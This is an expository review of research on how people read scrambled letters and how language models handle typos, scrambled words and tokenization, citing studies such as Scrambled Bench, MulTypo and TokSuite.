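Suppose a neuron responds to A with 4 and to T with 1. If the first and second letter positions both have a weight of 0.5, "AT" and "TA" each produce 2.5. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, "AT" produces 2.8 and "TA" produces 2.2. Unequal weights are therefore enough to register order, but the difference is small, so transposed strings look alike.

The model predicted how long people took to find one pair of letters among copies of another, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured times. Inconsistency in the data limited any model to about 0.90. If the brain had special detectors for common pairs such as TH, the model should have done worse on those pairs, but its errors were about the same as for rare ones. Turning the letters upside down made it harder for people to tell "AB" from "BA", but not "AA" from "BB". This suggests that familiarity with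 upright letters makes the weights more unequal.

Agrawal and colleagues then applied the model to lexical decision. They expected people to reject "epncil" faster than "penicl", which looks more like "pencil". Across 450 non-words, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with people's response times, compared with 0.36 for a standard count of the edits needed to turn one string into another. But they had fitted the model's weights to this task. With weights from an earlier search experiment, the correlation was 0.39, still slightly better than the edit count.

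In brain scans of 17 people, strings that looked alike produced similar activity in the lateral occipital region, which responds to the shapes of objects, but the correlation was only 0.16. Activity in the visual word form area, which responds selectively to words, was higher for strings that took longer to judge. Agrawal and colleagues propose that the first region holds the letter code and the second compares it with known words.

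Readers must also treat the lowercase and capital forms of a letter as the same letter at some stage, so a code made of shapes cannot fully explain how they recognise a scrambled word. In masked priming, the prime is in lowercase and the target is in capitals. The prime "jugde" still helps people recognise JUDGE, even though "g" and "d" look little like "G" and "D".

### The outline of a word

Masked priming also provides evidence against the idea that people recognise words by their outline. The lowercase prime "jugde" helps people recognise "JUDGE", even though the prime has tall and hanging letters and the word in capitals is close to a rectangle.

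The best evidence that readers use a word's outline is that alternating capitals, as in "CaSe MiXiNg", slow reading. However, alternating capitals also put each letter next to neighbours of an unfamiliar size, so the delay could come from difficulty with the letters. Agrawal and colleagues' model has no information about outlines, yet it predicted most of the differences in search times for mixed-case strings too.

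Experiments by Reicher in 1969 found that, after a brief flash, people are often better at reporting a whole word than one of its letters. Recognition could begin with letters and still give words this advantage if possible words help to identify letters while reading is still under way, as in the theory that Massol and Grainger tested. Reicher's result therefore doesn't show that people recognise the word first. The experiment by Pelli and colleagues with words in visual noise also suggests that recognition begins with letters. *Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* reports that models built from letters predict responses to real words as well as to meaningless strings. If readers had a detector for each whole word, these models should have predicted responses to real words less well.

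### Hebrew, Chinese and Tibetan

Most of this evidence comes from European languages, but Hebrew works differently. Most Hebrew words are built on a root, usually of three consonants, and ordinary text leaves out most of the vowels. The consonants k, sh and r spell "kesher" (a connection), "sheker" (a lie) or "keresh" (a plank), depending on their order. A reader who ignored the order would constantly confuse words.

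Velan and Frost tested people who read both Hebrew and English. According to the summary in *Flexible Coding of Morpheme Position Information in Tibetan Reading* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), transpositions seriously impaired their reading of Hebrew but had almost no effect on their reading of English. Because the same people read both languages, the difference must come from the languages or from how people learn to read them. Velan and Frost later found that transpositions affect Hebrew words without this kind of root, many of them borrowed from other languages, much as they affect English words.

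Frost concluded that readers learn how much letter order matters in their own language, and that tolerance of scrambled letters is not a basic property of reading. On this view, researchers who base their theories on English mistake a feature of English for a universal one. *From “cracking the orthographic code” to “playing with language”* takes a similar position, using Hebrew to argue against a single reading mechanism for all languages.

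Kinoshita and Norris, with Noam Siegelman, replied that Hebrew readers may begin with the same imprecise impression of letter order as everyone else. In their experiment, transposed primes did help Hebrew readers judge whether two words were the same. Few English words are close to "jugde", so a rough impression is enough to recognise "judge". In Hebrew the same impression often fits several roots, so the reader has to wait for the exact order. The Bayesian Reader is well suited to explaining this, because in that model the same evidence can be enough to identify a word in one vocabulary but not in another. Frost and these critics agree that the language determines how much disorder a reader can cope with, but disagree about whether it also changes how readers encode letter position. In *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*, Grainger, who helped to develop the open-bigram theory, lists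 the comparison between Roman and Semitic scripts among the field's unanswered questions.

Korean may be another exception. It has an alphabet, but writers group the letters into square blocks, one per syllable. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hidden prime with the right letters or syllables in different positions did not help readers.

In Chinese, the equivalent of transposing letters is swapping whole characters. This can change the meaning, as when 蜜蜂, "honeybee", becomes 蜂蜜, "honey". Readers slow down at such swaps, but experiments have found that swapped characters disrupt reading less than wrong characters do.

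Li and colleagues found the same in Tibetan, whose letters form syllables separated by a small mark. They tracked the eyes of 60 students reading sentences that each contained a two-syllable word that was hard to guess from context. The word was correct, had its syllables swapped, or had both syllables replaced. Students looked at words with swapped syllables for longer than at correct words, and at words with replaced syllables for longer still. The first fixation was about equally long for both kinds of error, so the advantage of having the right syllables appeared only later.

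In a second experiment, with 64 students, readers spent less time on common words than on rare ones before first moving on, but only when the syllables were in order. Li and colleagues conclude that readers recognise these words through their parts. These parts are units of meaning, so swapping them is more like writing "casebook" for "bookcase" than "jugde" for "judge". The experiments show that readers of Tibetan tolerate some disorder among syllables, but do not test how they store the order of letters within a syllable.

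## How well do language models understand scrambled and misspelled text?

Translation software used to handle misspellings badly. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems on words scrambled by a program and on real human spelling mistakes. The systems failed on text that people could still read easily, although training on misspelled text made them more robust.

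Five years later, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) found in *Unnatural Error Correction* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could read text too scrambled for most people. Given a sentence beginning "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna", GPT-4 correctly restored it as a report that the golfer Jon Rahm had won the 2023 Masters Tournament.

### Restoring a sentence and answering from it

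That sentence comes from Scrambled Bench, a set of tests that Cao and colleagues built mainly from news published between March and August 2023. The models were unlikely to have memorized such recent text in training. The researchers made three versions of each sentence. One used internal scrambling, another kept only the first letter of each word in place, and the hardest scrambled all the letters of every word. All three left numerals unchanged.

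In the first task, the model has to restore a scrambled sentence to its original form. In the second, it uses the scrambled sentence to answer a multiple-choice question whose wording and options are spelled correctly. Failure on the second task is better evidence that the model could not read the text, because answering questions is routine. A model might fail at the first task because restoring scrambled text is an unusual request and it misunderstands the instruction.

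The score for the first task is based on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Jugde" is two edits from "judge". The recovery rate is the share of this distance that the model removes:

recovery rate = (distance before − distance after) / distance before

With all letters scrambled, the sentences were on average about 134.7 edits from the originals. GPT-4's restorations were 5.47 edits away, so its recovery rate was (134.7 − 5.47) / 134.7, or about 96 per cent. A model that returned the scrambled sentence unchanged would score zero, and one whose reply was even further from the original would score below zero.

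For the second task, Cao and colleagues needed to know how many questions a model could answer without reading the evidence. They replaced the letters in the evidence with random ones, and GPT-4 still chose the right option 62.14 per cent of the time. It scored 97.69 per cent with the original evidence and 93.35 per cent with every letter scrambled. Their measure, relative performance gain, counts only the accuracy above the random-letter score:

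(93.35 − 62.14) / (97.69 − 62.14) = 0.878

GPT-4 therefore kept 87.8 per cent of the benefit of having readable evidence. In plain accuracy, it lost just over four percentage points.

| Model | Recovery rate, internal scrambling | Recovery rate, all letters scrambled | Relative performance gain, internal scrambling | Relative performance gain, all letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
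| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 78% | 91% | 66% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82% | 19% | 85% | 58% |
| Falcon 180B | 83% | Below 0 | 62% | 28% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71% | Below 0 | 75% | 34% |

All five models handled scrambled words fairly well when the first and last letters stayed in place, but only GPT-4 was almost unaffected when those letters moved too. Falcon and Llama 2 could not restore the fully scrambled sentences at all, yet the sentences still helped them answer some questions, so they must have extracted some information, perhaps a name or a single crucial word.

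Internal scrambling also changes fewer words, because it leaves short ones intact. To compare letter positions fairly, Cao and colleagues scrambled the same set of longer words each time but varied which two letters stayed in place. The models generally did best when the first and last letters stayed in place, and the first mattered more than the last.

### Realistic typos in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the kinds of mistakes people make when typing. Its program, MulTypo, imitates typing on the keyboards of 12 languages. It picks a word, favouring long ones, and then a letter, favouring those towards the end and never choosing the first. It deletes the letter, replaces it with one from a neighbouring key, adds an extra letter after it, or swaps two letters that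 a typist would hit with different hands. It doesn't change numbers, whether written as digits or as words such as "three". In this paper, a typo rate of 10 per cent means one typo for every ten words.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences had MulTypo's errors, and half had errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. In English, people found the typos natural in an average of 10 of MulTypo's 15 sentences and fewer than 5 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

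Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models, which anyone can download, from three families: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute's OLMo. They tested three sizes from each family, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

Typos lowered the scores of all three model families on all five kinds of task, and more typos lowered them further. At a typo rate of 10 per cent, the instruction-tuned Qwen models' scores fell from just over 50 to about 45 on reading comprehension but hardly changed on inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On maths word problems, these models scored about 40 without typos and about 27 at a typo rate of 70 per cent.

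Instruction tuning raised scores but did not make the models more robust. On the maths problems, the tuned Gemma models dropped from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40 per cent. In many cases the tuned models lost at least as many points as the base models, though they also started from higher scores. Cao and colleagues had found a larger gap between base and tuned models in 2023. With internal scrambling, the base version of Llama 2 70B had a recovery rate of 71 per cent and the chat version 32 per cent. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because any remark that a chat model adds to the restored sentence counts as errors. When the two versions answered questions about the same text, the base version was 81 per cent accurate and the chat version 83 per cent.

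Showing a model worked examples in the prompt did not help it cope with typos. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts with zero, one, three and five examples. The examples often raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen, but the gap between scores on clean and misspelled text stayed about the same.

The effect of typos varied widely by language. At a typo rate of 10 per cent, the Gemma models lost about 10 per cent of their score in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali and 12 per cent in Russian. They lost less than 3 per cent in French and German, and scored slightly higher with typos in English, presumably by chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope best in languages with plenty of training text and a Latin alphabet. Russian has plenty of text but a different alphabet, which fits Gemma's loss and OLMo's 16 per cent loss in that language. But Qwen lost less in Russian than in English, and Gemma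 lost nothing in Greek, so the alphabet cannot fully explain the differences.

Translation fits the same pattern. Typos reduced translation quality less when models translated from English into other languages than when they translated from those languages into English. The typos were only in the source text, so the difference probably reflects how well the models read each language.

### Familiar and unfamiliar errors

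Zhao and colleagues also compared three sources of typos on one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, in English, German, French and Hindi. The sources were MulTypo, corrections from Wikipedia's edit history, and random changes made without regard to keyboard layout.

| Task | MulTypo, 10% | MulTypo, 40% | MulTypo, 70% | Wikipedia, 70% | Random, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
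| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 30.5 | 30.6 |
| Maths word problems | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 22.5 | 24.2 |

At a typo rate of 70 per cent, MulTypo's errors did less harm than random ones on every task, and the difference was by far the biggest in maths. A separate comparison using Qwen3 4B found clear differences in maths and reading comprehension but none in inference.

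Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have learned from real typos in their training text. If "teh" often appears where "the" belongs, a model can learn to treat the two alike, but it has no examples to learn from when an error is one that nobody makes. An experiment by Cao and colleagues supports the idea that exposure to errors matters. They trained Llama 2 13B further on Wikipedia articles with neighbouring letters swapped in some words, and it became much better at restoring internally scrambled sentences. The same training on correctly spelled articles usually made little difference.

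But familiarity does not easily explain why the Wikipedia errors, which people really made, did about as much harm as random changes at a typo rate of 70 per cent. Some of them replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which is worse than a typo. MulTypo's errors may also be easier to read for reasons other than familiarity. The program never changes numbers or the first letter of a word, which is the most useful one. If the other two sources altered numbers, that alone could account for much of the gap in maths.

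### Why arithmetic suffers most

Several experiments found the largest losses in arithmetic. In one test by Cao and colleagues, models answered questions about everyday conversations. When the experimenters scrambled every letter of the conversations, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 76 to 46 per cent on arithmetic questions but stayed above 80 per cent on every other type. The test appears to have included only 46 arithmetic questions, judging by the reported percentages.

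Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on prompts containing misspelled words. They made each misspelling by swapping two letters or replacing one with a neighbouring key. When they raised the share of misspelled words from 5 to 30 per cent, average accuracy on school maths problems fell from 55 to 11 per cent with swapped letters and from 62 to 19 per cent with keyboard slips. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" made almost no difference, so prompt length alone does not explain the drop.

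One reason is that a maths problem usually gives each fact only once. A passage about a police investigation may mention the police, a suspect and an arrest, so a reader can work out a misspelled "detective" from the rest. But if "twelve" is garbled in "Tom has twelve apples", the other words don't help a reader recover it. Zhu and colleagues found that the damage depended on whether the model could find the lost information elsewhere in the prompt, and that numbers accounted for most of the failures in maths. If their typos also changed digits, turning 15 into 51, no reader could have recovered the right problem.

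Typos in small words can matter as much as typos in numbers. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, used a program to find the typos most likely to make a model fail. It estimated which words most influenced the model's reply, tried various typos in those words, and kept the most damaging one. In maths problems, it often selected words such as "many", "each" and "total".

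When a model works in steps, one mistake can also lead to errors in later steps. In an example from Gan and colleagues, a problem compares the number of novels someone wrote this year and last year. With "year" misspelled as "yar" and "has" as "haas", the model reversed the comparison, then built on that mistake and reached a wrong answer.

A few well-chosen typos therefore lower accuracy much more than random ones do. Mistral 7B, a small open model, solved 43.7 per cent of maths problems without typos and 39.2 per cent with four random edits. It solved 27.1 per cent with four chosen edits and 19.2 per cent with eight. Many of the chosen edits were extra spaces, which are not spelling errors in the usual sense. The typos that the program had chosen for Mistral affected GPT-4 less, lowering its accuracy from 88 to 81 per cent with eight edits.

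The way these tests are scored also makes arithmetic look more fragile than it is. A model that guesses will get about a third of the inference questions right, because there are only three possible answers, but it will solve almost no maths problems. If we count only accuracy above guessing, much as relative performance gain does, Gemma 3 4B lost more than half of its inference score and just over a quarter of its maths score between MulTypo rates of 10 and 70 per cent.

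Correcting for guessing also changes the ranking of tasks in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. One task asks which of two methods would achieve an everyday goal. With transpositions in 10 per cent of words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 75.8 to 63.0 per cent on this task and from 69.8 to 42.0 per cent in maths. The drop in maths was about twice as large in percentage points, but guessing scores 50 per cent on the two-option task. The model therefore lost half of its above-chance score on that task, compared with 40 per cent of its score in maths. All four models showed this reversal.

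Even after the correction, arithmetic stands out among the conversation questions. GPT-4 kept only 30 per cent of its relative performance gain on arithmetic, compared with at least 76 per cent on every other type. But when Cao and colleagues scrambled every word of the question in a set of harder maths problems, GPT-4 fell only from 66.9 to 64.2 per cent. GPT-3.5 fell from 52.8 to 29.9 per cent, so how badly arithmetic suffers depends heavily on the model.

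### Are larger models more robust?

GPT-4 was probably much larger than most of the models it beat, although OpenAI has not published its size. Comparing models from one family is a fairer way to study size, because their training is similar. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, testing Qwen3 models on school maths problems. In one condition, they scrambled all the letters of every word with three or more letters. In another, they chose 30 per cent of those words and made one deletion, one substitution, one transposition and one insertion in each.

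| Parameters | Correct spelling | Four typos in 30% of words | All words scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 59.0% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 77.4% | 30.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 90.9% | 33.1% | 7.1% |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 45.9% | 14.0% |
| 14 billion | 94.7% | 54.0% | 26.7% |
| 32 billion | 95.8% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| 235 billion | 94.8% | 50.3% | 71.6% |

Each increase in model size improved performance on scrambled text. The models with 8 billion parameters or more were almost equally good at correctly spelled problems, so better maths cannot explain why the larger ones did so much better on scrambled ones. With typos, however, the largest model did worse than the one with 32 billion parameters, possibly because it uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

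The largest model also did better when every word was scrambled than when fewer than a third had heavy typos. Zhuo and colleagues point out that a scrambled word still contains all its letters, while typos remove some and add others. When they tested the four kinds of typo separately on one model, deletions did the most harm and insertions the least. But letters in the wrong order can do more harm than wrong letters, as in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where transpositions hurt small models more than keyboard slips did in maths.

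The evidence that model size affects robustness is weaker when there are only a few typos. Zhao and colleagues write both that size does not guarantee robustness and that larger models are more robust. At a typo rate of 10 per cent, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 per cent of its original score and the largest lost 3.7 per cent. But the smallest started at about 24 points and the largest at about 61, so each lost a little over two points. The largest model therefore looks more robust only in proportion to its original score. In the Qwen family, the proportional losses were 5.7, 8.2 and 5.7 per cent from smallest to largest, which shows no trend with size.

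Differences in training can affect robustness more than differences in size. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, found no clear link between size and robustness among 12 small open models from several families. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared how well 41 models recognise what someone wants from a digital assistant. Qwen2 7B was the most accurate on correctly spelled requests, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced that of Qwen2.5 7B, a later model of the same size. The test used a single set of random typos, so the ratio may be different with another set.

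These results are compatible. A larger model clearly outperforms a smaller one from the same family when the text is badly damaged. Size helps less when the damage is light, and differences in training between families can easily outweigh differences in size.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that were small or are now old. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, on samples of 100 questions. It averaged 90.8 per cent across four kinds of task without typos, 81.5 per cent when one letter was changed to a neighbouring key in 10 per cent of words, and 85.8 per cent when letters were transposed instead. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, averaged 87.8 per cent without typos, 79.8 per cent with neighbouring-key typos and 81.8 per cent with transpositions.

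GPT-5.4 lost nine points to a few keyboard slips, while GPT-4 had lost only four with every letter scrambled, but these results do not show that newer models read misspelled text less well than GPT-4 did, because the tests differed. Cao and colleagues scrambled only the evidence, and a model could often find the answer by matching one name or phrase to a correctly spelled option. Zhu and colleagues put typos in the questions, and some of their tasks required several steps of reasoning. Their keyboard slips also replaced letters, whereas scrambling keeps them all.

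Some newer models can write out their reasoning, and perhaps correct the spelling, before they answer, but this does not always help. When GPT-5.4 reasoned first, keyboard slips lowered its score more, from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent. The samples in that test were small, and Zhuo and colleagues had more mixed results. Reasoning raised the largest Qwen3 model's score on maths problems from 50 to 68 per cent when 30 per cent of words had four typos each, but lowered it from 72 to 58 per cent when every word was scrambled. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a Chinese model that always reasons first, solved 90 per cent of the fully scrambled problems, compared with 94 per cent of the originals.

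GPT-4 is therefore no longer the only model that can read fully scrambled text. But OpenAI and its competitors have released stronger models since GPT-5.4, and neither GPT-5.4's results nor GPT-4's from 2023 show how well those models read such text.

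## What does a spelling error do to a model's tokens?

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a method that began in 1994 as a way to compress data. A program starts with a list of single characters and finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a large sample of text. It joins that pair into a new token, adds the token to the list and counts again. After many thousands of joins, common words have become single tokens. The program stops when the list reaches a size the developers chose. To process new text, the tokenizer splits it into single characters and makes the same joins in the same order.

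Suppose that a tokenizer has learned seven joins, in this order: o+r, l+e, p+r, o+b, pr+ob, le+m and prob+lem. It first splits "problem" into seven letters. No o comes directly before an r, so the first join does nothing. The other six apply in order, and the last combines "prob" and "lem" into the single token "problem". In "porblem", the first join produces "or", which leaves the p with no r to join. The tokenizer never makes "pr" or "prob", and it finishes with four tokens.

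| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| problem | problem |
| porblem (transposition) | p, or, b, lem |
| prodlem (substitution) | pr, o, d, lem |
| probklem (insertion) | prob, k, lem |
| prblem (deletion) | pr, b, lem |

Each misspelling is one typo away from "problem" but shares no token with it. A real token list is far longer and might split these words differently, but the same thing happens. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of "assembly", a single token that becomes "ass" and "sembly" when someone types an extra s.

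The result also depends on the text developers used to build the token list. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, point out that "teh" is more likely to have its own token if that text came from the web than if it came from carefully edited writing. A typo also adds few tokens if the tokenizer already splits correct words into very small pieces. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) reports that character noise raised the average number of tokens per word from 1.78 to 1.96 in German, but only from 5.43 to 5.48 in Arabic, where the average token was barely longer than one character.

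### Altered letters and missing words

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared the effects of altered characters and missing words on 18 open language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They either replaced characters at random or deleted whole words in 1,000 sentences, at rates of up to 50 per cent, then measured how much this changed each model's probabilities for the next token.

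The models responded to missing words in nearly the same way. The standard deviation of their scores averaged 2.0 per cent of the mean, compared with 4.8 per cent for altered characters. In a smaller group of models, the figure was between 4.6 and 5.5 per cent for keyboard slips, transpositions and the kinds of mistakes scanners make.

Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenizers. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged. Altering a character changes how the tokenizer splits the word, and the new split varies between tokenizers. To measure this, they counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original sequence into the corrupted one. With the byte-pair tokenizers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama, altering characters at a rate of 10 per cent changed the sequence 6.2 to 6.8 times as much as deleting words at the same rate.

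But altering 10 per cent of characters damages about 41 per cent of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), while deleting 10 per cent of words affects only 10 per cent. Altering characters therefore damages about four times as many words, which accounts for much of the gap. Dividing 6.5 by 4.1 leaves a factor of about 1.6 for each damaged word. The paper's figures for single edits also show a smaller gap, with one altered character changing 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one deleted word changing 1.0 to 1.7. A typo disturbs the tokens more than a missing word does, by a factor of perhaps two or three.

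The same problem affects another test by Tao and colleagues, on models that turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare meanings. They kept the share of altered characters constant but grouped them into longer and longer blocks. As the blocks grew from one character to 12, the disturbance to the tokens halved, and the spread between models fell from 14.3 to 5.6 per cent. They conclude that disturbing the tokens widens the spread. But longer blocks also affect fewer words, so the test cannot separate the two explanations.

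Tokenizers don't explain most of the variation among the 18 language models either. With 10 per cent of characters altered, the shift in probabilities ranged from 0.241 for Llama 2 7B to 0.363 for Qwen2.5 32B, on a scale where zero means no change. Nine of the models are from the Qwen family and all use the same tokenizer, according to Sun and colleagues, yet their shifts ranged from 0.253 to 0.363. The spread also depends on how the researchers scale the scores. When they measured each model's shift relative to its own largest shift, the spreads were 5.7 per cent for missing words and 7.0 per cent for altered characters, a much smaller difference.

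The best evidence in the paper that tokens matter comes from CANINE, a model that receives one token per character. Tao and colleagues gave it and three models with ordinary tokenizers the same further training, then tested how well they judged the similarity of two sentences. With 10 per cent of characters altered, CANINE kept 70 per cent of its original score and the others kept 49 to 55 per cent. Missing words affected all four about equally. The noise damaged the same number of words for every model, so that number cannot explain CANINE's advantage, although CANINE also differs from the others in its design and earlier training.

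### The same spelling in different pieces

Retokenization changes a word's tokens but keeps its spelling, as in the control in which Tsuji and colleagues split "young". Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, give the example of "probable", which the tokenizer would encode as one token but a researcher can feed to a model as "prob" and "able".

Splitting correctly spelled text into different tokens usually does little harm. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested models on 20 benchmarks and found that instruction-tuned ones kept up to 93.4 per cent of their performance when the text was split at random, and 90.8 per cent when every character was a separate token, even though they had seen only the usual splits in training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level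 Tokenization Robustness*, found evidence that the early layers can put the words back together.

Base models handle retokenized text less well. They capture its meaning but treat it as misspelled, then imitate the supposed mistakes until their replies become nonsense.

How much accuracy falls also depends on the task. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, made about three extra cuts for every original token in questions for Llama 8B. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points on six sets of ordinary questions, and by 11.5 points on puzzles about the letters inside words. Such puzzles require exact information about which letters a token contains, while ordinary questions mostly require the model to recognise the words.

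Jain and colleagues tracked OLMo 2 7B through training to see when it learned to treat different tokenizations of the same text alike. They gave it programming problems, tokenized in the usual way and at random, and compared the hidden states of the last token. The difference shrank during training in the early and middle layers but grew in the final one. Prompts with typos showed the same pattern. The model therefore became less sensitive to random tokenization and typos, but both still affected it.

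Jain and colleagues also compared how often the model wrote a working program after each kind of damage. It failed more often with re-cut prompts than with misspelled ones, which seems to contradict the idea that typos do extra harm by changing letters. But the two sets of prompts did not match, so the experiment doesn't show which does more harm when both disturb the same number of tokens. The re-cut prompts were longer, so they probably contained more broken words, and each typo changed only one letter in a token. They suggest that typos may also have helped by prompting the model to try different solutions, since a problem counted as solved if any one of several attempts worked.

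### Surviving tokens or surviving letters

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, propose that the damage depends on how many of a question's original tokens remain. They built a program, HIVE, that imitates typing mistakes and the changes that dictation introduces. They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths, programming and multiple-choice questions.

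Across 18 kinds of change, the share of original tokens that remained correlated with the change in accuracy at 0.79, while the share of new tokens correlated at only −0.28. Adding fillers such as "um" made questions 46 per cent longer in tokens but kept 94.7 per cent of the original tokens, and accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. The most harmful change was rewriting a dictated question as concise written English, which kept only 52.1 per cent of the original tokens and lowered accuracy by 15.3 points.

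However, most of these changes involved dictation, and a rewrite that replaces many tokens may also change the question. An automatic judge found that only 73 per cent of the compressed questions kept their original meaning. Excluding the compressed questions raised the correlation slightly, to 0.82, so they alone did not create the pattern. But token survival may still partly reflect how much of the original meaning remains.

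The rule works less well for typos. In one comparison by Hu and colleagues, replacing 15.7 per cent of the characters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while transposing or duplicating the same share lowered it by 2.4. Yet a transposition breaks up a token much as a substitution does. Neither "porblem" nor "prodlem" keeps the token "problem" in the table above, though "porblem" keeps all seven letters.

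Another of their results is even harder to explain by counting tokens. Making three edits in each of 20 per cent of words did about twice as much harm as making one edit in each of 50 per cent, even though the single edits hit far more words and so must have broken more of the original tokens. But a word is usually still recognisable after one typo and often isn't after three. Together with the success of models on text cut into separate characters, this suggests that a model can cope with a broken token as long as enough of the right letters remain.

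Reasoning before answering can help a model work out a misspelled word from its remaining letters. On 164 maths problems, random letter replacements lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by 7.3 points without reasoning and caused no measurable loss with it. With reasoning, the loss from compressing the questions grew from 27.0 to 33.5 points. A misspelled word still contains clues, whereas compression may remove a fact altogether.

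Hu and colleagues also found that transpositions did less harm in maths than keyboard slips, whereas Zhu and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that HIVE never alters numbers, while the other test may have swapped digits.

### Fourteen tokenizers compared

Models from different companies differ in much more than their tokenizers. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters, each with a different existing tokenizer but with the same design, the same mixture of training text and, as far as possible, the same starting values. They tested the models mainly on 40 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers wrote altered versions of the questions with misspellings, missing accents, grammatical mistakes and other variations.

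The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model lost, for seven of the tokenizers. "Noise" includes typos, spacing errors, scanning errors and letters replaced by lookalikes from another alphabet. The last column also covers changes that have little to do with spelling, such as mathematical formatting.

| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Noise in other languages | Average of all changes |
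|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 | 4% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Comma | 5% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 7% | 14% | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Aya | 14% | 19% | 25% | 26% |
| Tekken | 18% | 14% | 21% | 27% |

TokenMonster had the smallest average loss, even though its 32,000 tokens came entirely from English text and some of its rivals have about eight times as many. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" at the start of a text and another for "hello" after a space, but TokenMonster uses the same token for both. It also checks the text ahead before splitting a word. Altıntaş and colleagues think its loss was small because it splits the same word more consistently. But it started from lower accuracy on the unaltered questions.

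A larger list of tokens does not protect a model from typos. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after measuring how far typos diverted four models' attention. Typos diverted Gemma's attention more than Mistral's, even though Gemma's list is about eight times as long.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer choice affects robustness more than model size does. Their models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all trained with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, had average losses of 26, 26 and 22 per cent. But noise, the category that contains typos, was the exception, so size may still matter for misspelled text. The test started from only 40 general questions, so small differences between tokenizers may depend on which questions the researchers chose.

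### Training on damaged text

Developers can train the model on misspelled text instead of changing the tokenizer. Tao and colleagues did this with several language models. Altering 10 per cent of characters shifted the models' next-token probabilities by an average of 0.30 on the researchers' scale before the extra training and 0.17 after it. Training on text with missing words reduced the effect of altered characters by the same amount. The comparison models had received no extra training, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional training itself rather than from the errors in the text.

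They also tested whether the training improved two Qwen2.5 models' accuracy at sorting news articles by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. This time the comparison models also received extra training, but on correctly spelled text. Each cell gives accuracy after training on correct text, then after training on text with altered characters.

| Model and task | No characters altered | 10% altered | 30% altered |
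|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, reviews | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7 billion parameters, news | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| 7 billion parameters, reviews | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

The paper highlights the first and last rows, in which the training did not reduce accuracy on correct text. In the other two rows, it lowered accuracy on correct text by 3 or 4 points and also lowered accuracy when 10 per cent of characters were altered. The training improved accuracy in every row only at the heaviest noise level, where about five-sixths of five-letter words contain an error. Few people type that badly, so the training could easily do more harm than good in ordinary use.

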